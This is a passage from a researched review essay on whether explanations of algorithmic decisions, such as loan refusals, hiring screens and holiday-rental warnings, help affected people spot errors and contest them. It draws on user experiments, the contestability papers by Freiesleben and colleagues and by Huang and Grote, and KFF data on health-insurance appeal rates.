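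The FCA's data list may have worked like that warning. It printed £180,000 next to an average of £43,166, which showed people what was unusual about the applicant. The other letters drew attention to the debt, the one thing the algorithm had already taken into account.

The two sets of results support each other because the tasks were so different. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied users estimating a number with a linear formula, and they noted that results might differ for yes-or-no decisions and decision trees, among other cases. The FCA's experiment used both, with participants acting as the people the decisions were about, and an explicit rule again made mistakes harder to spot. The causes may differ, however. Too much information could explain the apartment results, but in the FCA's experiment, participants were most likely to leave the refusal over a single debt unchallenged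 when they got a short letter.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations often helped people discover general faults in a model or its data, although in one study they made users worse at identifying incorrect predictions. A developer can find general faults by looking for patterns across many cases, but an applicant has only her own case, where an apparent fault may be a sound rule that happened to go against her.

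Later experiments have varied the task instead of repeating either design exactly. In a 2025 car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who found the AI system more transparent made more harmful changes, but they also switched to correct answers more often, to almost the same extent. This correlation fits the earlier pattern, in which people who feel they can see how a system works follow it more but don't get better at telling when they should.

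### Confidence without accuracy

The explanations that made participants in the FCA's experiment feel better informed also made them less accurate. With the data list, 62% felt they had enough information about how the lender had reached the decision. That share rose by 12 points with feature importance, 13 with the combined explanation and 16 with the rule, while accuracy fell by 3, 4 and 7 points respectively. A lender that chose its letters by customers' ratings would have favoured the rule, which had the lowest accuracy. John-Mathews had warned of this risk.

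Confidence also rose, from 72% with the data list to between 76% and 78% in the other groups. But the question was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, which is closer to willingness to object than to certainty about having judged correctly. Someone can reasonably feel readier to object after reading a fuller letter. Confidence was also highest with the feature-importance explanation, which had the smallest loss of accuracy, so confidence didn't rise steadily as accuracy fell. Still, people's confidence didn't indicate which explanation helped them most.

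Cohen, Feng and colleagues measured confidence more directly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded their answers and confidence three times: before any help, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
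| AI system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI system's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The group was small and confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, but the same people gave all three sets of answers, so differences between groups can't explain the rise.

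In two studies, the explanations that went with higher confidence did not improve people's performance. Steyvers and colleagues, whose work with 301 people is summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts how business processes will turn out. Among participants in the high-accuracy condition, those who saw rules were the most confident in their decisions. Yet rules barely changed people's scores, which averaged 2.27 out of 4 before the explanation and 2.23 after.

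Explanations can improve both confidence and accuracy when readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When the system was wrong, people found the correct answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only the system's answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With these explanations, they also accepted more of the system's correct answers. They rated these explanations the clearest of those tested, and in this case the explanations they found clearest did help them judge the answers.

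Readers can check the explanation of a logic question step by step. Participants could also check the FCA's false entry, but neither the letter nor the profile gave them a way to determine whether £180,000 a year should outweigh one unpaid debt. Even on the logic questions, people given the best explanations in the experiment left more than half of the AI system's mistakes uncorrected.

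## Can an explanation supply grounds for overturning a decision?

Someone who suspects a decision is wrong still has to persuade somebody with the power to change it. Huang and Grote distinguish two standards her evidence might have to meet. Under a triggering standard, she only has to show a serious possibility of error, and the organisation then has to review the decision. Under an overturn standard, her evidence has to be strong enough to reverse it. If Joan tells the bank that its system seems to give one missed payment too much weight, she may get a review, but she needs stronger evidence to get the loan.

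### The case for explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of all automated decisions, favourable or not. These were meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it and show them how to get a better one in future. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She doesn't need to know how the model works to use this, and the lender keeps its trade secrets.

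Wachter and colleagues thought that people who knew the reasons for a decision could spot inaccurate data, doubtful inferences or other flaws in the system's reasoning. They also saw that a single counterfactual explanation might mention only a correct fact that the person can't change, so they suggested giving several.

The value of an explanation also depends on how the organisation handles challenges. If a reviewer ignores the system's result and decides afresh, an explanation of the original decision will make no practical difference to the new one. An explanation could help if the reviewer takes the result into account, or if the organisation checks the data and runs the system again. In CK's case in 2025, the CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people a binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, which Wachter and colleagues had believed in 2017 that it did not.

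In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) examined how people get from an explanation to an objection. They distinguish two problems with machine learning models. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules even when they can inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Explanation methods mostly deal with inscrutability, so people still rely on intuition to judge whether a rule is defensible. If a bank refused Joan a loan and explained that it would have approved a larger one, she would suspect a fault, because she expects larger loans to be harder to get.

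People can judge a rule by intuition when it is obviously good or bad. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and people can't distinguish those from accidents in the data by intuition. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations, with free help from experts, when they deal with institutions they can't avoid, such as schools, courts and lenders. She bases this right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced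 in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that people have no such right in most cases. They disagree with Vredenburgh about what organisations owe people. Even if she is right that people typically need explanations to defend their interests, an explanation might not be enough to win a dispute.

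### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations don't provide sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. They first define a correct decision, using the decision-maker's own standards.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose Joan's bank converts its points into an estimated probability that an applicant will repay, and approves anyone above 90%. Joan's 30 points, with the false missed payment included, become an estimate of 86%.

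The normatively correct decision is the one the bank would make if it knew the future. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so if Joan would repay, the correct decision is to approve her. "Normatively" here refers only to the bank's aim, whether or not that aim is just.

Since the bank can't see the future, it has to rely on features and accept some risk of error. The epistemically correct decision applies the bank's threshold to the true probability:

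Approve if p(x) > τ

Here x stands for Joan's true features, p(x) is the probability that someone with those features will repay, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold, 0.90 in this example. The bank doesn't know p(x) either, and its records may be wrong. Its actual decision therefore follows a slightly different formula:

Approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

The model's estimate p̂ has replaced the true probability, and the recorded features x̃ have replaced the true features. Suppose 93% of people with Joan's true features repay.

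| Decision | What it depends on | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would repay | Nobody knows yet |
| Epistemically correct | The true probability for her true features | 93%, so approve |
| Actual | The model's estimate for her recorded features | 86%, so refuse |

The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the record, the model, or both are wrong. An epistemically correct decision can also be normatively wrong. If a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repayment is above 90%, and the true probability for a group of 100 applicants is 86%, it correctly refuses them all under its rule, although about 86 of them would have repaid. The bank accepts this because a default costs it much more than a lost customer. A refused applicant therefore gains little by showing that she would probably repay, since she has to show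 that her chance of repaying is above 90%.

### Errors somewhere near the applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what this person would do | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't what this person's features warrant | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
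| Somewhere contestability | The model would decide wrongly about some similar person | Counterfactual explanations and Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar person, perhaps without changing any decision | LIME |

Only normative and epistemic contestability concern the decision about the person herself. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the common explanation methods don't provide either level of contestability, even when people combine them with correct intuitions about lending.

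Counterfactual explanations let an applicant appeal to the intuition that similar people should get similar decisions. If a very small change would have reversed the result, she can object that such a small difference shouldn't have mattered. LIME runs many slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The applicant can see which way each feature pushed the estimate and object if one pushed the wrong way. Anchors finds a short rule, such as a combination of loan length and account type, that almost guarantees the same decision for similar applicants whatever their other features. The applicant can object that some other fact about her should have been decisive.

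Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. The explanation method LIME also showed that asking for more raised the model's estimate for this applicant. The mistake could equally be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382, and if it is the approval, the refusal was right. Most people would still take these explanations as proof that the refusal was wrong.

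The paper also illustrates this with a counterexample that uses a single feature running from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals the feature, and the threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people above 0.5. A faulty model instead approves people between about 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, who receives a correct counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her just above 0.25. She is right that two people so similar should get the same decision, but the lender should have refused both, so the error she has found is the other person's approval.

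LIME can be even less conclusive. Above 0.5, the faulty model's estimates fall as the feature rises, when they should rise too. LIME would correctly show this for an applicant at 0.6. But the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so the trend hasn't caused any wrong decisions for applicants with values close to hers.

The intuitions can also be mistaken. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. Very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment, so a higher income need not mean a better chance of repayment.

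The German model was 68% accurate on data where approving everybody would have been 70% accurate, so a real lender's model should produce fewer absurdities. But the logical argument holds however often they occur. A conflict with intuition can't prove a particular decision wrong, which matters most under an overturn standard. It is still some reason to look again, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it can be a starting point for a challenge, though a weak one because most models make errors somewhere.

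### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse Joan's refusal

**A wrong data entry.** Joan asks for her data, finds the missed payment and uses her bank statements to prove that it wasn't hers. She must also show that the error affected the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues would give her "what-if" access, so that she could enter other values and see what the model predicts. With the missed payment removed, she has 40 points and the estimate rises to, say, 94%. The bank should then approve her. If the estimate had risen only to 89%, the entry would still have been false, but correcting it wouldn't have got her the loan.

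The argument depends on the model being right about the corrected application. Joan doesn't have to prove that it is, because the bank could only dispute this by questioning the model it used to refuse her.

**Equally good models can disagree.** Now suppose the missed payment was Joan's after all. To train a model, developers make many choices that have no single right answer. Some are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. With a different seed, the bank's model might have been just as accurate overall but approved Joan. When equally accurate models disagree about an individual, researchers call it "predictive multiplicity."

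Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 62 refuse Joan and 38 approve her. The 62 are wrong if she ought to be approved, and the 38 are wrong if she ought to be refused, so a model picked at random has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least as large as the share of models in the minority. A bank that trains only a few models will tend to underestimate that share. With two models, the estimate would average about 24% in Joan's case, because the two would often agree by chance.

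This doesn't mean there is a 38% chance that Joan's refusal was wrong, because the 38 models that approve her may be the mistaken ones. The formula also ignores which way the bank's own model decided. If 99 models approve Joan and the bank happened to use the only one that refuses her, the smaller share is 1%, just as it would be if 99 models refused her, but her case for a reversal is much stronger. Joan therefore needs to know the split itself. A split of 62 to 38 against her shows that the result depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human to look at her application, but it doesn't show that the human should approve it.

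The spread of the models' estimates also matters. If all 100 fall between 88% and 92%, Joan is a borderline case under every model. If they range from 60% to 99%, the bank has little idea how people like her behave and has more reason to ask her for further information.

Suppose instead that Joan's record is accurate and nearly all the models reject her application. She shows the bank that she has £20,000 in savings, which the application form had no question about. If 96% of people with her features and that much in savings repay their loans, the bank should approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for overlooked facts that are enough to change a decision. In another of their examples, a student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts and a version history to show that she wrote the essay herself.

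The principle behind this is that people should base decisions on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that an ideal model makes no more mistakes, on average, when it has more evidence. If every mistake counts equally, this holds only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose that 200 applicants look identical and 91% of them repay. A bank with a 90% threshold approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. It then learns something that divides them into two groups of 100, with repayment rates of 89% and 93%. It now refuses the first group, 89 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 7 of whom default, so it makes 96 mistakes. The bank is still better off by its own standard, since a 90% threshold makes sense only if a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer. More evidence reduces the total cost of the bank's mistakes, but it can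 also lead the bank to make more of them by refusing more applicants who would have repaid.

Overruling evidence is also the hardest kind to assess. The bank's model doesn't include savings, so nobody can look up the 96%. Joan has to argue that her savings make enough of a difference, and the reviewer has to judge whether they do.

### Which faults a counterfactual explanation can reveal

Huang and Grote start from common ways decisions go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help the affected person show the error. They have the triggering standard in mind, so they require less of an explanation than Freiesleben and colleagues do.

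A counterfactual explanation can be most powerful in cases of discrimination. Someone who learns that she would have been offered an interview if she had been white may need no other grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations are insufficient, but their conclusion applies only to disputes about accuracy. They call a refusal correct if it fits the true probability. Such a refusal can still be discriminatory, but they deliberately set that kind of objection aside.

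Often, though, the person has to prove more. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. His challenge to the rejections would succeed only if a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to connect the low score with his illness and show that the illness didn't matter for the work. Reports from previous jobs helped him do that. Another applicant with the same score and explanation might have no such reports.

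It is also hard to ensure that people receive the right counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji who would have got the job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the explanation about race. An employer might also pick the explanation that suits it, which the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

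The number of tests needed to check for every kind of discrimination grows quickly, because features such as race and sex may matter only in combination. A woman who isn't white might have been refused an interview even if only her race or only her sex had been different, while a white man would have been offered one. Two such features give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. This is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The explanation shows him which fact about himself to bring up, although it doesn't show that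 the prediction is wrong. Explanations could help people find overruling evidence in this way, even if they would never be enough to reverse a decision on their own. But Yaojun needed to know a good deal about diet and anaemia to make the connection.

Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. If the explanation includes that ratio, she can recalculate it and see the mistake. But clerical errors are random, so the explanation could just as easily cover a different factor. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

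A counterfactual explanation that happens to mention the false entry can do more than Freiesleben and colleagues' main conclusion suggests. If Joan read that she would have been approved had her record shown no missed payments, she would know that the entry was false and that correcting it would change the result. Together with her bank statements, the explanation would meet the researchers' own test for overturning the refusal.

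### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times. Behm could test whether a higher personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. Joan could remove the missed payment and see the result. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend almost the same what-if access, although they present it as going beyond explanations. Both proposals give people counterfactual information about the changes they care about, rather than those the organisation chooses to mention.

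Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Model owners also worry that applicants would learn to manipulate the features the model uses, which is easier for people who are well off. But limiting queries also makes it less likely that a person with a good case will find the evidence for it.

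People with only a few queries would have to choose them well. They could start with the most likely fault, or test for several kinds, such as with one query about finances and another about sex or race. Either way, they need some idea of what could have gone wrong. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits better than anyone but can't tell which ones the doctor needs to hear about. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but he may not have realised it had anything to do with a personality test.

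Huang and Grote therefore take up Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers help people choose their queries and interpret the answers. A case worker who had seen many complaints about the same model would know where it tends to fail. But employing case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

Neither paper tested its proposals on lay people. In the FCA's experiment, people were good at catching a false entry but worse at finding faults in the algorithm's reasoning. In the Karlsruhe experiment, giving participants control over counterfactual explanations didn't improve their understanding, but they weren't looking for errors.

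### Who can obtain the evidence?

Joan can check her own data and collect proof of her savings, but only the bank can run its model on a corrected application or train 99 alternatives. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle her to this help. The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. A right to an explanation could include what-if access. The researchers also suggest that Recital 71, an introductory passage in the GDPR that calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, supports telling people how much equally good models disagree.

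The argument is stronger for what-if access than for predictive multiplicity, because a what-if query provides the kind of counterfactual information that the CJEU suggested in CK's case. No court has required a company to train extra models for a refused customer, and a recital isn't binding in the way an article is.

Even if the bank had to report predictive multiplicity, it would choose which models to compare. It could make the disagreement look small by training models that closely resemble its own. Freiesleben and colleagues would prevent this by requiring the bank to draw the models at random from all plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's data. Joan couldn't check whether the bank had done so, but an auditor or regulator probably could.

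The two papers differ on how willing the bank would be to help. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a customer who proves that she will repay is helping the bank. Huang and Grote see the relationship as adversarial, because an organisation that admits a mistake may lose trust or face a lawsuit. Both can be true of the same bank. It loses a little profit when it wrongly refuses Joan, but it may lose more by paying someone to investigate her complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out who should provide the evidence, or who should mediate, when interests conflict. They add that if an organisation can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

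### Disputes about the system itself

Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to give way if Joan can show that it has broken its own rule. But this doesn't help her if she thinks the rule itself is bad. She might object that a 90% threshold turns away too many people who would repay, or that years at an address shouldn't count. Huang and Grote also treat such objections as separate from contesting.

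The distinction helps identify what evidence a person needs, but people who are unhappy with a decision may not make it. The lay people Schmude and colleagues interviewed also asked what a system was for and whether it was right to use it.

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes explaining the choices made in building and deploying a system, and the reasons for them. Developers decide what the system should predict, which data to collect and which unusual cases to discard. Each choice can harm somebody. Discarding unusual cases, for example, may remove members of a minority from the data. Developers already publish documents that describe a model or dataset, but these are mostly for other professionals. A process-centric explanation is for decision subjects and their lawyers, and gives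 reasons that they can dispute. If Joan learned that the bank counted years at an address only because the data were cheap to obtain, she could argue that this is a poor reason to disadvantage recent immigrants.

Such explanations are difficult to produce because developers often don't realise they have made a debatable choice. Yurrita and colleagues call for training, for tools that record how changes to the data affect fairness, and for better communication between engineers and other staff. Organisations would also have to give employees time and incentives to write their reasons down, but an organisation that expects a challenge might have an incentive not to record them. Yurrita and colleagues set out a research programme and didn't test any explanations, so it isn't known whether lay people would find them useful.

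Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue for stating the values and purposes behind a system. They want justifications to present several points of view, invite disagreement and suit the relationship between the organisation and the reader. One of their two sample sheets about the Austrian algorithm gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification can harm job-seekers. The other lists the ethical principles the employment agency said it had followed. They suggest adding another sheet on whether the agency met those principles in practice.

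That addition is important because Kolářová and Schmude recognise that an organisation could write a justification that satisfies readers but isn't true. They also expect justifications to make some people more willing to accept an unfavourable decision, which is welcome if the decision is sound. But in Tomaino and colleagues' field experiment, the sentence about financial well-being reduced enquiries without telling customers anything about their own case, and a justification could work the same way.

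An honest justification would still fill a gap in Freiesleben and colleagues' proposal, because Joan can't show that the bank has broken its own rule unless she knows the rule, including the 90% threshold and its purpose. People can also test a stated principle. If the bank claims that its system doesn't disadvantage people who have recently moved to the country, an applicant could change only the years at her address, from one to ten, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval.

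## What happens when people try to challenge a decision?

Suppose Joan has spotted the false entry and found the bank statements that prove it wrong. She still has to find out where to send them, get someone to read them and wait for an answer. Few people get as far as an appeal. In one large American health insurance programme that records appeals, nearly nine in ten denials go unchallenged.

### What an appeal requires

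In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI. One was that people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 responses to the proposal to find out what respondents thought this would involve.

Together, the responses describe a sequence of steps. A person first has to learn that a decision has been made about her and that she can challenge it. She needs an explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and then a clear way to request a review. The review leads to a new decision, which she may also be able to challenge. Respondents also wanted the process to be affordable, and several insisted on a human reviewer. Some wanted groups to be able to complain together, because discrimination is hard to see in a single case.

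Many respondents thought people couldn't contest a decision without an explanation, but they said little about what the explanation should contain. No one described in detail how a person would ask for a review. National Australia Bank warned that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias and inconsistency. Most responses came from academics and companies, so they mainly show what institutions expect of an appeal.

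People who have tried to appeal describe more basic problems, which a better explanation of the original decision would not have solved. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision about their content or account. Many had trouble with the process. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users never received an answer.

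### A warning about a holiday rental

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists what they would need to contest a decision. In interviews in the summer of 2023, each person imagined receiving a letter in which their city, with help from an AI system, accused them of renting illegally. The letter, a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

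The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not yet used. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the owner is letting it illegally, and a civil servant decides whether to investigate. Participants saw a feature-importance explanation of their own case. The street counted most (+3.87), then whether the report was anonymous (+2.5), then facts about the property such as its floor area.

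All the participants first wanted to know why the city had singled them out, and they couldn't find the answer in the explanation. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed," and added, "Don't give me these numbers." This objection is reasonable, because living on a particular street isn't an offence. The explanation shows why the system flagged the address, but to justify a penalty, the city has to show that the owner broke a rule.

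How participants would respond depended on their situation. Someone who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed them the evidence. Someone with a licence could produce it, and the system's reasoning would no longer matter. Someone who had never let the home would have to prove that they hadn't. This was the only situation in which some participants wanted to question the system itself.

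In one study of 21 people, participants' ability to challenge a decision depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Those with moderate knowledge wanted to ask about privacy and bias in the data. Most of those who wanted to challenge the weights in the explanation, or how developers had built the model, had worked on fairness in AI. Nine of the 21 participants had a background in computer science or engineering, so a more typical group would probably have made even less use of the weights.

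Participants wanted help from other people more than further detail about the model. They hoped for a human reviewer who would listen to them. Many also wanted a neutral third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and might know of similar cases. Challenging the system seemed more feasible in a group. One participant said he would not attack the AI system if he knew nobody else who had received a letter, but he could imagine forming a consortium to discredit it if he knew several people who had.

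Many also resented having to prove their innocence at all. They thought employees should catch the system's errors before sending a letter, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would spend correcting a mistake.

### Who decides, and who reviews

The same research group then tested how much human involvement matters. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) told 223 people about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI system decided on its own whether to send a warning. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the system's output and decided.

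People rated the civil servant and the AI system together as more capable, benevolent and honest than the AI system alone. They also rated the process as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The higher ratings for ability and honesty statistically accounted for the difference in fairness. But the civil servant's involvement didn't convince people that the city meant well. Average benevolence ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, were −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without.

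In the 2023 experiment about Kim's loan, the bank employee checked only the decisions that the system was unsure about, and this oversight had no detectable effect. The civil servant in the other experiment made every decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may see a human as more effective in that role. Both experiments concerned the original decision, so they don't show what people want from a reviewer on appeal.

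In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers for appeals because they expect to be able to influence them. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This preference doesn't show that human reviewers are more accurate, because someone with a weak case has as much reason to want a persuadable reviewer as someone with a strong one.

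*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a choice experiment that compared an appeal with other safeguards among 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six characteristics of the systems to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

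| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| A human decides among applicants who pass an AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
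| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

Offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen from roughly 42% to 58%, averaged over its other features. Offering an explanation raised it slightly less than an appeal did, and less than half as much as having a human make the decision.

Wang and colleagues tested whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If so, people should value it more when a system makes more mistakes. For example, an appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help five of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and fifteen if it wrongly rejected 30%. But the appeal's effect on people's choices hardly changed between those error rates, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points.

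They take this as a sign that people value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows them respect. People may instead not do this sort of arithmetic when they compare two lists of six characteristics. The descriptions also left out how often an appeal succeeded, so participants had to guess. Either way, an employer could probably make its system more attractive by offering an appeal that rarely changes anything, at least until applicants learned how rarely it did.

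People may care more about how a review works than about who carries it out. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to the reviewer's identity.

### How many people appeal

People may value a right of appeal but never use it. Some of the best figures on whether people appeal come from American health insurers, which must report denials and appeals to the government. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed these reports for several programmes.

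Patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, can choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve them in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurers' refusals to pay for care that patients have already received, under plans that people buy for themselves on the government website HealthCare.gov.

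| Type of denial | Year | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization, Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Prior authorization, traditional Medicare | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| In-network claims, HealthCare.gov plans | 2024 | Less than 1% | About 34% |

In the HealthCare.gov plans, patients appealed at least 262,982 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, or roughly three in every thousand. When the insurer rejects an appeal, the patient may be able to take it to an independent reviewer. Patients did this at least 5,881 times, after about 4% of rejected appeals.

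Not all of the 99% of denied claims that patients didn't appeal were good cases. A quarter of the reasons insurers reported were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and some of these would leave a patient with nothing to complain about. With prior authorization, the patient is still waiting for treatment, and the doctor who ordered it can help argue for it.

Many people also don't know they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they couldn't. People who don't know they can appeal won't do so, however clearly the insurer explains its decision.

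These figures mix decisions that involved AI with decisions that didn't. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review prior authorization requests, but the insurers' reports cover only the numbers of decisions and appeals and their outcomes. The figures in the table also predate the government's trial of AI in prior authorization for traditional Medicare, which began in six states in January 2026. They show how people respond to denials in a field where some decisions involve AI, but not whether AI makes people more or less likely to appeal.

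### What would the others have won?

Four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, but patients and doctors choose which denials to challenge and may pick the ones they expect to win. The success rate therefore doesn't show that most people who didn't appeal would have won.

Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 lead to an appeal. The insurer reverses 93 of these and upholds 22. Nobody reviews the other 885, so we can't use the success rate of appeals alone to work out how many of all denials would be reversed if appealed. The share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those 885 would have succeeded, to 98%, if all of them would have.

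The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded each year. If people had at first appealed only the strongest cases, the success rate should have dropped as they appealed weaker ones. Many of the denials that went unchallenged in 2019 could therefore probably have been reversed. But insurers also changed which services needed authorization over this period, so the mix of denials was different in 2024.

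Comparisons between types of service suggest the opposite. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. We would expect this pattern if people who rarely appeal save their effort for strong cases, although the services differ in many other ways.

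A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer could then have been right to refuse at first and to approve the treatment once it had those documents. Joan's case was similar, because the bank's form never asked about her £20,000 in savings. The most useful explanation for such a patient would name the missing document, and wouldn't need to describe how any model works.

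To estimate how many unappealed denials would have been overturned, an insurer or regulator could review a random sample of them. The reviewers would need to ask for missing documents, as they would in a real appeal, or they would underestimate how many people had a good case.

### Would clearer reasons lead to more appeals?

If explanations help people contest decisions, clearer reasons should lead to more appeals from people with good cases. Researchers can't test this with the published figures, which don't link appeals to what patients were told. The reasons that insurers give the government are also often vague. In HealthCare.gov plans in 2024, the most common category for denied in-network claims was "Other", at 36%, while lack of medical necessity made up only 5%. The letters patients receive may be more specific, but researchers can't use these categories to compare people who received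 a clear reason with people who didn't.

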